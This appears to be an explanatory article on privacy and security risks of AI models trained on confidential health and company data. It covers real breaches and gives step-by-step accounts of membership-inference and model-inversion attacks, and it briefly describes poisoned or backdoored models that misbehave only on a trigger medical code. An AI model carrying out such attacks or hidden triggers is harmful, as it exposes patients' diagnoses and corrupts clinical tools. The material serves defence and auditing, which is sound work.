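# Securing AI models trained on confidential data, and sharing information about their vulnerabilities

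## What changes when a model is trained on confidential data

Hospitals, drug companies and other organisations train AI models on records that they have a duty or a strong reason to keep secret. In medicine, these are usually electronic health records (EHRs), which store a patient's history of diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. A hospital might train a small model on its EHRs to predict which patients will need intensive care. Or it might fine-tune a foundation model, which means training it further, on the hospital's own notes. A foundation model is a large model that a developer has trained on broad data and that others then use for many tasks.

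Training a model on confidential records creates a second thing to protect besides the database. The model is a file of numbers that software has computed from the records. An outsider may be able to learn something about patients from that file, and someone who tampers with the records may be able to damage the model. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, sort attacks by whether they run from data to model or from model to data, and argue that a weakness in either the data or the model compromises the other.

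One hospital's records pass through four stages on the way to the ward, and different people can reach them at each.

| Stage | What there is to protect | What can go wrong | Who has the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Full records, with names | Theft, snooping, false entries | Staff with a login; software suppliers; outsiders with stolen or fraudulent credentials |
| Training set | A copied extract, often without names | Theft or careless upload of the copy; tracing records back to patients; planted records | Researchers and data engineers; data suppliers; anyone who can write to a source that the trainers copy |
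| Trained model | A file of numbers, and every copy of it | Theft of the file; inferences about who or what was in the training set; hidden changes | Anyone who holds the file, including a thief; the supplier of the base model; partners in joint training |
| Daily use | Typed questions, fetched records, answers | Leaks between patients or to an outside company; probing of the model through its answers | Any user; the company that runs the service |

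### The database and the training set

The largest known losses happen in the first stage, which doesn't involve AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, an intruder copied files from NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest municipal health system in the United States. The intruder may have got in through a breach at a supplier, according to *Data Breach at NYC Health + Hospitals* (2026), an alert from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The health system has confirmed that at least 1.8 million people were affected. An extortion group claims 12 million, but nobody has confirmed that figure, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026). The intruder still had access nine days after staff first noticed something suspicious.

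Insiders do damage on a smaller scale. Paubox's *Weill Cornell Medicine discloses insider breach* reports that a former employee of the New York medical school looked at the records of 516 people for reasons unrelated to the job. Michigan Medicine told patients that, according to the records-software company Epic, outsiders had fraudulently obtained data through a network for exchanging records over about two years. A hospital with these problems should probably fix them before worrying about what its models might leak.

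To train a model, someone has to copy records out of the database in bulk. The usual precaution is de-identification, or removing names and other direct identifiers. The remaining data can still be distinctive, because few people share the same sequence of dates, diagnoses and operations. The copy is also often stored somewhere with fewer controls than the database.

Between 10 and 20 June, people at Weill Cornell entered patient information from radiology examinations into AI tools for processing with machine learning, without the patients' permission and against the institution's privacy policies (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*). The institution found out on 6 September and published a notice on 5 November. The data included medical record numbers, accession numbers (which hospitals use to identify images), dates and times,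 the names of doctors and facilities, and clinical details such as diagnoses and treatment plans. The data did not include patients' names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

That absence gives some protection, though less than it might seem. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* (Aroua, Kammoun and colleagues, 2026) counts a medical record number as a direct identifier, like a name, because anyone who can look it up in the hospital's system can identify the patient. A stranger without that access would have to identify the patient from the clinical details. Weill Cornell found no evidence of misuse. It suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training.

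This sort of accident can happen even in an approved study. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that on 25 May someone mistakenly uploaded a patient file to an external AI platform during a study that its research ethics board had approved. The file may have held record numbers, dates of birth and some orthopaedic details.

### Why the model becomes a second thing to protect

During training, software feeds records to the model in batches, compares the model's predictions with what the records contain, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, to reduce the error. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as which drugs go with which diseases and which test results tend to come before a diagnosis. It also retains some details of particular training records, which is called memorisation.

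Models memorise some patients' data more than others'. Aroua and colleagues cite experiments in which language models memorised rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text, even when the models showed no sign of overfitting (fitting the training data too closely). In clinical data, the rare sequences come from patients with rare diseases or unusual histories, who are also the people a neighbour or employer could most easily recognise.

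A hospital that would not send its records to forty other hospitals may well want to send them a model trained on those records, sell the model, or publish it alongside a paper. The access controls on the hospital's database do not protect these copies. Each recipient can probe the model on their own machines for as long as they like, without the activity appearing in the hospital's logs.

The hospital also cannot correct the model one record at a time. If a patient withdraws consent, staff can delete a row from the database, but in the model that record's influence is spread across many parameters that thousands of other records also changed. The sure remedy is to retrain the model from the start without the record and replace every copy already in circulation. Methods that require less computation try to approximate that result, but it is hard to prove that one of them has worked.

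### The attacks, and the access each one needs

An attacker most often has the same access as an ordinary user, which security researchers call query access. They can send the model inputs and read its answers, which sometimes come with a probability or confidence score. An attacker with a copy of the model file can do all this unobserved and can also inspect the parameters. Write access to the training data is separate, and an attacker can have it without any access to the model.

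*Membership inference* means working out whether a given person's data was used to train a model. The attacker needs query access to the model and that person's record, or something close to it, and checks whether the model is unusually confident or accurate on it. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, if an HIV clinic trained the model on its patients' data, learning that someone is in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

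Two rates describe how well such an attack works: the true positive rate, which is the share of members it flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-members it flags. Suppose a hospital trained a model on the records of 1,000 people from a town of 100,000, and an attacker tests the whole town with a true positive rate of 50 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The attack flags 500 members and 990 non-members, so only about a third of the people it flags are members. With a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, it would flag only about ten non-members, and nearly everyone it flagged would be a member. An attack that looks weak on average can therefore be serious if it flags few non-members.

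Published results on language models vary widely. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, Aroua and colleagues report one attack that scored close to 0.9 against small fine-tuned models, and a broad evaluation in which attacks on large pre-trained models scored around 0.5. They attribute the gap to the size and specialisation of the models and the data. The lower figure offers a hospital little reassurance, since a model fine-tuned on its own limited records is much more like the small fine-tuned models. Average scores also conceal how risk varies between individuals, so researchers have begun to audit diagnostic models patient by patient.

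*Model inversion* uses a model's output, together with some known facts about a person, to infer an attribute the attacker does not know. An employer who knows a worker's age and prescriptions could try each possible diagnosis and see which one best fits the model's output. The attack needs query access, preferably with confidence scores. Aroua and colleagues instead call this attribute inference, and keep "inversion" for the rebuilding of training examples, as when earlier researchers recovered recognisable faces by repeatedly querying a facial recognition system. If the model has learned only that a certain drug usually goes with a certain disease, the employer's guess works equally well on people who were never in the training set, and it is debatable whether the model has leaked anything about them.

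*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce parts of its training data. In the version that Aroua and colleagues describe, the attacker has the model generate a lot of text and keeps the passages to which it assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. The attacker needs only query access that returns probabilities. Developers can test their own models for this weakness by placing a *canary*, a random marker, in the training data to measure what the model memorises. A model cannot derive a random string from general medical knowledge, so if it completes the canary, it must have memorised it.

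*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the model misbehaves. The attacker only needs to be able to write to a source the trainers will use, such as a public web page or a shared data set, and experiments suggest that altering a very small share of the text can be enough. A supplier can tamper with the model more directly. Aroua and colleagues describe attackers who upload ready-made models to public repositories. These models perform normally on benchmarks and misbehave only when a particular medical code or symptom phrase appears. A hospital that starts from such a model inherits the fault even if its own records are clean.

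An attacker who can only query a model may end up in nearly the same position as someone who has stolen it. Wang and Luan point out that an attacker can sometimes build a working copy of a model by querying it many times, then use the copy to pursue the training data. Building the copy is called model extraction, which is different from extracting the training data. One attack can also affect another. Poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, and planting a hidden trigger in a model can make it harder to copy afterwards.

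### Daily use

Aroua and colleagues conclude that in deployed systems, patient information escapes mainly through the way hospitals connect language models to clinical work. The easiest leaks may therefore have little to do with a model's parameters. Many systems use retrieval, where software fetches documents from a store of records and adds them to the model's input. If the store's access rules are loose, a user can extract its contents through a series of questions. A shared assistant with poor separation between sessions can carry details of one patient into a conversation about another. The temporary memory that the hardware keeps during a conversation may also hold a whole telemedicine transcript, which technicians could see while debugging.

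Staff also paste records into tools that their employer never approved. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients that a worker had done this (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). According to an unsigned local report, *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), the worker uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment at the Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore between May and September, and may have included names, record and account numbers, departments and medications.

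The hospital told the employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the document, and asked the tool's operator to delete the data too. It also offered patients a year of credit monitoring, the standard remedy for a breach. That remedy doesn't suit this breach well, because the spreadsheet contained no Social Security or financial account numbers. Patients might instead fear that someone will learn which drugs they take, which credit monitoring can't detect.

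Smaller cases suggest that the habit is common. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026) describes an employee at a psychiatric facility in Washington State who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries that included names, diagnoses and medications. The state notified twelve patients' families, and a similar incident at a second hospital affected four patients. The article also cites survey figures from the *HIPAA Journal*, a trade publication on US health privacy law, showing that 40 per cent of hospital staff had come across colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20 per cent admitted to using them themselves.

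The incidents at Weill Cornell and Johns Hopkins were failures of data handling, not attacks on models. Staff handed the records over directly, so nobody had to infer them from a model's answers. The evidence for the attacks on models that Aroua and colleagues catalogue comes from researchers' experiments, which show what is possible but provide little evidence of how often anyone attacks a hospital this way. The two problems overlap when the operator of an outside tool keeps what users upload and trains on it, because the records then become part of a model that the hospital can neither control nor inspect. To keep the records out of that model, a deletion request has to reach the operator before the training run begins.

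### When the secret belongs to a company

The four stages are much the same for companies, with formulas, source code or laboratory results in place of patient histories. Leaked health records harm the patients, who mostly had no say in the security arrangements, whereas a leaked trade secret harms its owner, because the secret was valuable only while competitors did not know it. The value of company data is also far more concentrated in a few records. A drug company might leak a thousand routine assay results without much consequence but lose years of work if one formula leaked. An average leakage rate across all records is a reasonable first measure for a hospital, but it could fail to show that a company's most valuable record had leaked.

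The breach at Mercor in 2026 involved secrets of this kind. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In late March a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code stole login credentials from systems that installed the library, and Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion gang called Lapsus$ then claimed to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, relayed unconfirmed reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. A rival with such a dataset could tell which skills a laboratory was trying to teach its next model.

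How much data got out is unclear. The gang claims to have taken 939 gigabytes of source code alone, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a security monitoring service, but extortionists have reason to exaggerate. Mercor (2026), which has reason to play down the breach, announced in June after an investigation with outside forensic experts that the effect on customer information was "very limited", since many customers work on their own platforms. It acknowledged that the breach had affected sensitive information about some of its experts. Mercor also said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it. That seems to conflict with Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, which reports that Meta ended its work with the company after a security review.

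In June of the same year, Meta paused a programme that recorded employees' mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training, after leaving sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). A keystroke log contains whatever people type, so it can end up containing a company's secrets without anyone having decided to include them.

### Terms for protection and reporting

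*Differential privacy*, one of three kinds of protection that recur in this field, means adding noise during training so that any one record can change the result only within a proven limit. A number called *epsilon* (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger protection. Aroua and colleagues find that stronger privacy often reduces clinical performance, sometimes enough to make a model unfit for critical work. The limit also suits patients better than companies, whose secrets may be repeated across many documents. If the limit applies to single documents and a formula appears in three hundred of them, the guarantee for each document provides little protection for the formula.

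*Federated learning* means training one model across several organisations that exchange model updates but keep their own data, so the records don't have to be collected in one place. However, each partner, or whoever combines the updates, can study them, and in experiments that Aroua and colleagues cite, a single update was enough to reveal substantial portions of the training text. A *secure data environment* is a controlled computer system where approved people analyse records that may not leave it. If the model has to stay inside as well, the hospital keeps some control over who can query it and who can take a copy.

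Most of the vocabulary for reporting problems comes from software security. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use. A *flaw* is any defect in an AI system that causes harm or risk, including a vulnerability. A model that recommends the wrong dose for children has a flaw even if no attacker is involved. *Coordinated disclosure* means telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, each numbered so that everyone can refer to it the same way. An *ISAC* (Information Sharing and Analysis Center) is a membership body through which an industry shares threat information.

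These arrangements fit a case like LiteLLM fairly well, because the malicious code was in particular releases of one library and was removed within hours of being discovered. They fit a model that leaks confidential data less well. If a hospital finds that its fine-tuned model repeats patient notes, the cause may lie in its own training, in the base model, or in the tool that connects the two. Every other hospital that started from the same base model may have the same problem without knowing it. Systems such as FLARE-AI are meant to send one flaw report to all the organisations concerned.

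## Identifying patients in the training data of diagnostic models

A diagnostic model takes an X-ray, an electrocardiogram or a set of test results and returns the probability that the patient has some condition. It doesn't write text, so it can't repeat anyone's notes, and earlier attempts to identify whose records had been used to train such models did no better on average than guessing. In *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined the risk to individual patients and found some whose presence in the training data an attacker could establish almost without error. The researchers come from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Imperial College London and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, and *Nature* published their study in June.

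### The likelihood-ratio attack

Researchers first tried to use published statistics to detect whether a person was in a medical dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to trained models. One target was a model that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 Texas hospital stays to predict each patient's main procedure. Shokri and colleagues could only send it records and read the probabilities it returned.

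They therefore trained ten "shadow models" of their own on similar records. Because they knew which records each shadow model had been trained on, they could train another model to distinguish a shadow model's answers about those records from its answers about new ones. Against Google's model, this method was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

An attack's average accuracy can mislead. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tried the simplest possible attack on an image classifier, which flags an image as training data if the model classifies it with very little error. The attack was right 60 per cent of the time overall, but only 48 per cent of the time among the 1 per cent of images with the lowest error, where it should have been most reliable. Some images are so easy that a model classifies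 them correctly whether or not it has trained on them.

The attacker does much better by setting a separate threshold for each record, as Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) also stress in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*. Carlini and colleagues set these thresholds by estimating how models behave when trained with and without the record. Their likelihood-ratio attack on a patient whose chest X-ray shows pneumonia would run as follows.

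1. The attacker collects records that resemble the target model's training data and draws many random samples from them.
2. They train a reference model on each sample, adding the patient's X-ray to half of the samples and leaving it out of the rest. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 reference models in most of their experiments.
3. They show the X-ray to every reference model and note the probability p that it gives to the correct diagnosis. These probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, so the attacker converts each one to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads the values into something close to a bell curve.
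4. They fit one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on the X-ray, and another to the values from the models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a spread.
5. They show the X-ray to the target model and convert its probability in the same way.
6. They divide the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. The result is the likelihood ratio. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, they conclude that the X-ray was in the training data.

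Suppose the reference models typically give pneumonia a probability of 73 per cent if they have not trained on the X-ray and 98 per cent if they have. These probabilities convert to log-odds of about 1 and 4. Suppose also that the log-odds in each group follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the target model gives 97 per cent, which converts to about 3.48. A model that trained on the X-ray is about 19 times as likely to give that answer as one that did not. If the pneumonia were obvious, both groups of reference models might give 98 per cent, and the attacker could not determine from the target's 97 per cent whether it had trained on the X-ray.

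On the image classifier, Carlini and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack flagged one non-member in a thousand. It found 8.4 per cent of the members, while the simple attack found none. A second version, which found 7.1 per cent, needs less computation. It leaves out the reference models trained on the record and only checks whether the target model's confidence on that record is surprisingly high. The attacker can therefore train the remaining reference models once and reuse them against any number of people.

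In the full version, the attacker can also use the reference models to measure how far apart the two curves are for each patient. Before querying the hospital's model, the attacker can then predict which patients the attack will work on.

### A score for each patient

Knolle told Physics World that "privacy that only works on average has little meaning" (*Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*). He and his colleagues attacked models trained on seven established clinical datasets, including one of 21,799 electrocardiograms and another of 377,110 chest radiographs. DHInsights' *In AI training data, underrepresented populations face greater privacy risks* (2026) also lists mammograms, retinal images, skin images and electronic health records among the data. The audit assessed risk per patient rather than per record, because one patient often contributes several similar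 records.

To measure each person's risk, Knolle and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC), the 0.5-to-1 scale on which researchers also score attacks across whole datasets. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the formula:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the bell curve for models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models that were not. Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen model trained on the record is more confident about it than a randomly chosen model that was not. For the X-ray above, the gap between the means is 3, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2), or about 0.98. For the patient with obvious pneumonia, it is 0.5.

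Knolle and colleagues found that the attack scored near-perfectly on some patients even where it did little better than guessing across the whole dataset. The attacks failed on a large share of the data, according to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). A hospital that audited only the average would have seen an attack that mostly failed, and released the model. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr had already found the same pattern outside medicine. Jälkö and colleagues report that, at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, their attack could detect one particular record 99.9 per cent of the time while detecting 4 per cent of records on average.

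Larger models exposed more patients. DHInsights reports that the share of patients with near-perfect attack success rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, but it compares the smallest *datasets* with the largest *models*. The study's abstract attributes the increase to model capacity, so DHInsights probably meant the smallest models. Even so, it is unclear whether the two figures describe one dataset or all seven, so they don't establish that a typical hospital model exposes a tenth of its patients.

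The direction of the effect, with larger models more vulnerable, is easier to believe. Carlini and colleagues compared image classifiers of different sizes within two families and found this pattern in both. A model with more parameters can fit individual records more closely, and Knolle told Physics World that this produces the small shifts in probability that the attack detects.

Audits of this kind may exaggerate how easily patients can be identified. Researchers seldom have enough patients to draw a fresh sample for each reference model, so they usually train all the models on overlapping samples from one fixed pool. The models then resemble each other more than models trained on independent samples would, which makes the two bell curves too narrow and their overlap too small. Jälkö and colleagues calculate that if each model trains on half of the pool, the measured variance may be only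 about half of the true variance. On that basis, a measured AUC of 0.98 would correspond to a true one of about 0.93. This correction can be too large, because some of the variation between models comes from randomness in training, which the size of the pool does not affect.

Jälkö and colleagues confirmed the bias on census records and images, including pathology slides, but did not rerun the Munich audit. If the audit has this flaw, a correction would reduce the number of patients with near-perfect scores, but the most exposed patients would still be far more exposed than average.

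### Why unusual patients stand out

Adding one more case of ordinary pneumonia to training data that already contain thousands barely changes a model. But if the data include only one patient with a rare lung disease, most of what the model learns about that disease may come from that patient's record, and removing that record will noticeably lower the model's confidence.

Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to a training set of 50,000 to test whether they were easier to detect than the originals. Correctly labelled images from a slightly different source were somewhat easier to detect. Images with random labels, which no model could predict without having seen them, were much easier.

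Knolle and colleagues found that the exposed patients in the medical data came disproportionately from groups with little representation in the dataset, whether grouped by disease status, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Anything rare in the data can raise the risk, even if it isn't a trait of the patient. For example, a person could be at higher risk because a technician took their scan from an unusual angle.

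In one emergency department dataset, according to DHInsights, records of Black patients were 31 per cent more common among those at highest risk than their share of the dataset would predict. Records of cancer patients were 18 per cent more common, and those of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126 per cent more common. If "highest risk" means the top 1 per cent, the group that Knolle described to Physics World, then a Medicaid patient's record had about a 2.3 per cent chance of being in that group, compared with 1 per cent for records overall.

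Diagnostic models often make worse predictions for minority patients, and the usual remedy is to recruit more of them. But the first few recruits would take on the most privacy risk, because the training data contains few records like theirs. Recruiting many patients at once would probably reduce the risk for each of them, although hospitals rarely start that way. Patients who hear about the risk may also decline to take part, which would keep the group small.

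### What a positive result is worth

False alarms matter even more when members are rarer than in the earlier example of a town of 100,000. Suppose a hospital trains a cancer model on 1,000 people from a city of a million, and an attacker who has the whole city's records can find 10 per cent of the members.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 10% of 1,000 = 100 | 10% of 1,000 = 100 |
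| Non-members flagged | 0.1% of 999,000 = 999 | 0.001% of 999,000 ≈ 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a member | 100 / 1,099 ≈ 9% | 100 / 110 ≈ 91% |

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) uses the general formula πT / (πT + (1 − π)F) for the chance that a flagged person is a member, where π is the share of members in the population, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. In the example, π is 0.001.

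The same arithmetic applies even to the patient whose X-ray had a near-perfect AUC of 0.98. If the attacker knows only that she lives in the city, the chance that the target model trained on her X-ray starts at 1 in 1,000. The model's answer was 19 times as likely if it had trained on her X-ray as if it had not, which raises that chance to only about 2 per cent. If the attacker sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack would detect her membership 46 per cent of the time, and a positive result would be right about 32 per cent of the time. At a false positive rate of 0.001 per cent, the attack would detect her membership only 10 per cent of the time, but a positive result would be right 91 per cent of the time.

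In practice, an attacker would usually be interested in one person rather than a whole city, and would already know something about them. Suppose the attacker knows that their target was a patient at the hospital, and that one in ten of its patients' records went into the training set. With a true positive rate of 10 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a positive result is now right about 92 per cent of the time. This background knowledge helps the attacker as much as making the attack a hundred times more precise.

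The attacker must also achieve the intended false positive rate without seeing the hospital's list of members. Many published evaluations avoid this problem by using the target model's own membership labels to set the threshold. Jebreel and Sánchez set it from the reference models instead, as a real attacker would have to. Against one well-trained image classifier, they aimed for 0.001 per cent and got an average of 0.033 per cent, though the rate varied widely between target models. In the city example, an error of that size would produce about 330 false alarms instead of 10, and the chance that a flagged person is a member would fall from 91 per cent to 23 per cent.

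### Whether careful training solves the problem

Jebreel and Sánchez also argue that researchers have made the attack look strong by testing it on badly trained models. They retrained the image classifier with standard precautions against overfitting, such as randomly altering the images during training. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the share of members that the attack found fell from 10.3 to 2.7 per cent. When they started from a model pretrained on a large public image collection, the share fell to 0.5 per cent. The classifier's accuracy on new images rose from 93.6 to 97 per cent.

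*Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban, 2026) reports an even larger drop, from 19.6 to 0.18 per cent, after combining several kinds of random alteration, which also improved accuracy. A hospital should want these precautions for better diagnoses, even if it is not concerned about privacy.

Carlini and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to be easier to attack, and that some models with the same gap between training and test accuracy differed a hundredfold in vulnerability. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of safety. Jebreel and Sánchez recommend dividing the model's average error on new records by its average error on training records, because this ratio also captures overconfidence. The ratio was 71 for their original classifier, although its accuracy on the two sets differed by only about six percentage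 points. Better training brought the ratio below 2.

None of this refutes the Munich findings. The experiments used everyday images, traffic signs and shopping records, and they mostly measured success across all records. Even with an average of 0.5 per cent, the attack could still find a few people nearly every time. Someone would have to repeat the patient-level audit on medical models, with and without the precautions, to find out whether the most exposed patients benefit as much as everyone else. They might not, since a model can only learn about a rare disease from the few patients who have it.

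One of Jebreel and Sánchez's results does bear on individuals. They repeated the whole exercise 12 times, changing only the random numbers. Across these runs, 4,833 images were flagged as members in at least one run, but only 367 in all 12. Rankings by vulnerability were more consistent, with two runs sharing, on average, 330 of their 500 most exposed images.

Part of a patient's risk therefore comes from chance events during training. A hospital that audits one run and protects only the patients at the top of the list will miss others, so it should protect a wider group or audit several runs. A patient whose record stands out in only one run out of 12 is still exposed if the hospital releases the model from that run.

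### What the attacker must already have

In TUM's announcement, Georg Kaissis, one of the study's senior authors, says an attacker needs the patient's record, access to the model, and the means to run models built on the same type of data. One could fairly ask why anyone who already has a patient's record would go to such trouble to learn one more fact about them.

If an attacker has stolen a patient's full electronic health record, learning that it was in a training set adds almost nothing, because the diagnoses are already in the record. The attack is more useful when the stolen record is only a fragment, such as a scan or a page of laboratory results. TUM gives the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test on its own does not reveal that someone has cancer, but evidence that this model was trained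 on it makes it likely that they have or had the disease.

It is less clear how closely the attacker's copy has to match the one in the training set. Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested a language model that answers questions about health records in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. They compared an attack that used the exact questions and answers from the training data with one that used paraphrases. Both scored an AUC of 0.54 over 20,000 examples. Since this is barely better than chance (0.5), the result is only weak evidence that paraphrases work as well as exact copies. The study also reports only averages, so some individuals may still be exposed, as Knolle and colleagues found in diagnostic models.

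The similar data is easier to get than it sounds. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, the attack worked just as well when the reference models and the target model had no training images in common, provided the images came from the same source. It worked less well when the sources differed, as they might if someone used scans from Texas to attack a Munich hospital's model. Shokri and colleagues carried out their attack without real data by generating artificial records and keeping those that the target model classified with high confidence. They warn that this may fail for high-resolution images, which are common in radiology.

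Computing power is a modest obstacle to attacking small models. Carlini and colleagues needed about six minutes to train each of their image classifiers, so training 256 in sequence would take around 26 hours. Large medical models would need far more computing power. The attacker also does not need to know exactly how the hospital built its model, since a similar design gives almost the same results.

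Access to the model is the factor the hospital can control most. A screen that shows a clinician only "pneumonia" gives an attacker much less information than one that shows a probability to several decimal places. Carlini and colleagues left open whether attacks that use only the final label can succeed at low false positive rates. Hiding the probabilities helps only while the model file stays inside the hospital. The Munich team recommends strict access control and differential privacy in addition to patient-level audits.

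These requirements make a casual criminal an unlikely attacker. Criminals who have broken into a hospital can extort money with the files themselves. A data broker or a company that scores insurance risks seems more plausible, because it would already hold parts of many people's records and could spread the cost of the reference models across all those people.

### When membership reveals a diagnosis

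In Knolle's example, a woman recovers from cancer and donates her data to research. Years later, she applies for private supplementary insurance. By then, someone has worked out that her data helped to train a tumour model. The insurer finds this out through an outside data company and charges her more, and she never learns why.

Many insurers would gain nothing from this attack because they can ask applicants about past illnesses. The attack would matter more where the law forbids insurers to ask, or if the attacker were an employer or relative with no right to ask.

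An insurer would not need much certainty, however. Suppose that 5 per cent of people in the city have had cancer and that the model's training set contains only cancer patients. A flagged person with a 9 per cent chance of membership then has about a 14 per cent chance of having had cancer (9 per cent from possible membership, plus 5 per cent of the remaining 91). Jebreel and Sánchez point out that weak results leave people with plausible deniability. Deniability would matter a lot in court but less to an insurer, which sets prices by probability and could charge more for a risk that has nearly tripled without accusing anyone of hiding an illness.

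Membership also reveals something about a patient only to the extent that the training set differs from the general population. Ben Glocker of Imperial College London, quoted by Ntumba in the college's announcement, says membership may reveal little if a model was trained on a broad population, but more if the patients share a disease or a hospital. If a screening programme trains a model on everyone who attends, proof of membership shows only that a person attended. If researchers train a model on equal numbers of cancer patients and healthy volunteers, proof of membership raises the chance that a person has cancer from 5 to 50 per cent. If they train it only on cancer patients, proof of membership shows that the person has cancer.

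Membership in the training data of a single-hospital model can reveal a little or a lot. For a general hospital's chest X-ray model, it reveals little beyond where someone had an X-ray, but for a psychiatric clinic's model, it could be as revealing as in the earlier example of the HIV clinic. Researchers usually describe how they selected their patients when they publish a model, so an attacker who can establish membership will often know what it implies.

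## Health-record models: telling memory from medical knowledge

An attacker who has part of a patient's record may want a model to supply missing details, such as a genetic marker or a psychiatric diagnosis. The model will often guess correctly, because illness is partly predictable. Someone who sees only a correct guess cannot tell whether the model memorised that patient's record or inferred the answer from what it learned about patients in general.

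### Guessing a gene from a warfarin dose

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke, and too much can lead to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, account for part of the difference, so researchers have built models that predict a patient's dose from their genes, age, height, weight, race and other medication. They often publish the model while keeping the patients' data private.

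In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) used such a model in reverse to guess patients' genes. They fitted it to 2,644 patients from an international dataset and set aside another 853. Their attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some background, such as age and race. The attacker also knows how common each attribute is and how large the model's errors tend to be, which researchers usually publish. The attack, which Fredrikson and colleagues called model inversion, has four steps.

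1. List every possible patient who fits the known facts, with one entry for each combination of the unknown attributes, including the gene.
2. Run each entry through the model and note the dose it predicts.
3. Give each entry a weight, which is higher if the predicted dose fits the real one and if the entry's attributes are common.
4. Add up the weights for each variant of the gene and choose the variant with the largest total.

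In symbols, the total for a gene variant g is

score(g) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · ∏ pᵢ(xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all entries x with that variant. Here y is the real dose, f(x) is the predicted dose, π is the probability of the real dose given that prediction, and pᵢ(xᵢ) is the share of people with that value of attribute i.

Suppose the attacker knows everything about a patient except which VKORC1 variant they carry. The patient takes 22 milligrams a week, and the model's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 milligrams. The calculation below uses invented figures for the three variants.

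| Variant | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit to the real dose | Weight (share × fit) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 35% | 42 mg | 0.14 | 0.05 | 9% |
| A/G | 36% | 32 mg | 0.61 | 0.22 | 39% |
| A/A | 29% | 22 mg | 1.00 | 0.29 | 52% |

Without the model, the attacker would guess A/G, the most common variant, and have a 36 per cent chance of being right. With it, they would guess A/A and have a 52 per cent chance.

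The real inversion attack did slightly better than this. Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant was right 36 per cent of the time, and the attack raised that by up to 22 percentage points. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues built to predict the variant did only about five points better than the attack. The attack failed on CYP2C9, where guessing the most common variant was already right 75 per cent of the time and the dosing model added nothing.

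### Whether this is a leak

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected in 2016 that inferences like this one are simply science. The link between VKORC1 and warfarin is a fact of pharmacology that also holds for people who have never given their data to a study. If one of the 2,644 patients had refused to take part, the model would have been almost the same, and so would the attacker's guess about that patient.

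The warfarin results mostly support McSherry. The attack was about three percentage points more accurate for VKORC1 on the patients in the training data than on the 853 others, so roughly 19 points of its 22-point advantage would also have held for people outside the training data. The other three points seem to come from information leaked about the patients in the training data, since Fredrikson and colleagues found a similar average gap when they divided the patients in 100 different ways.

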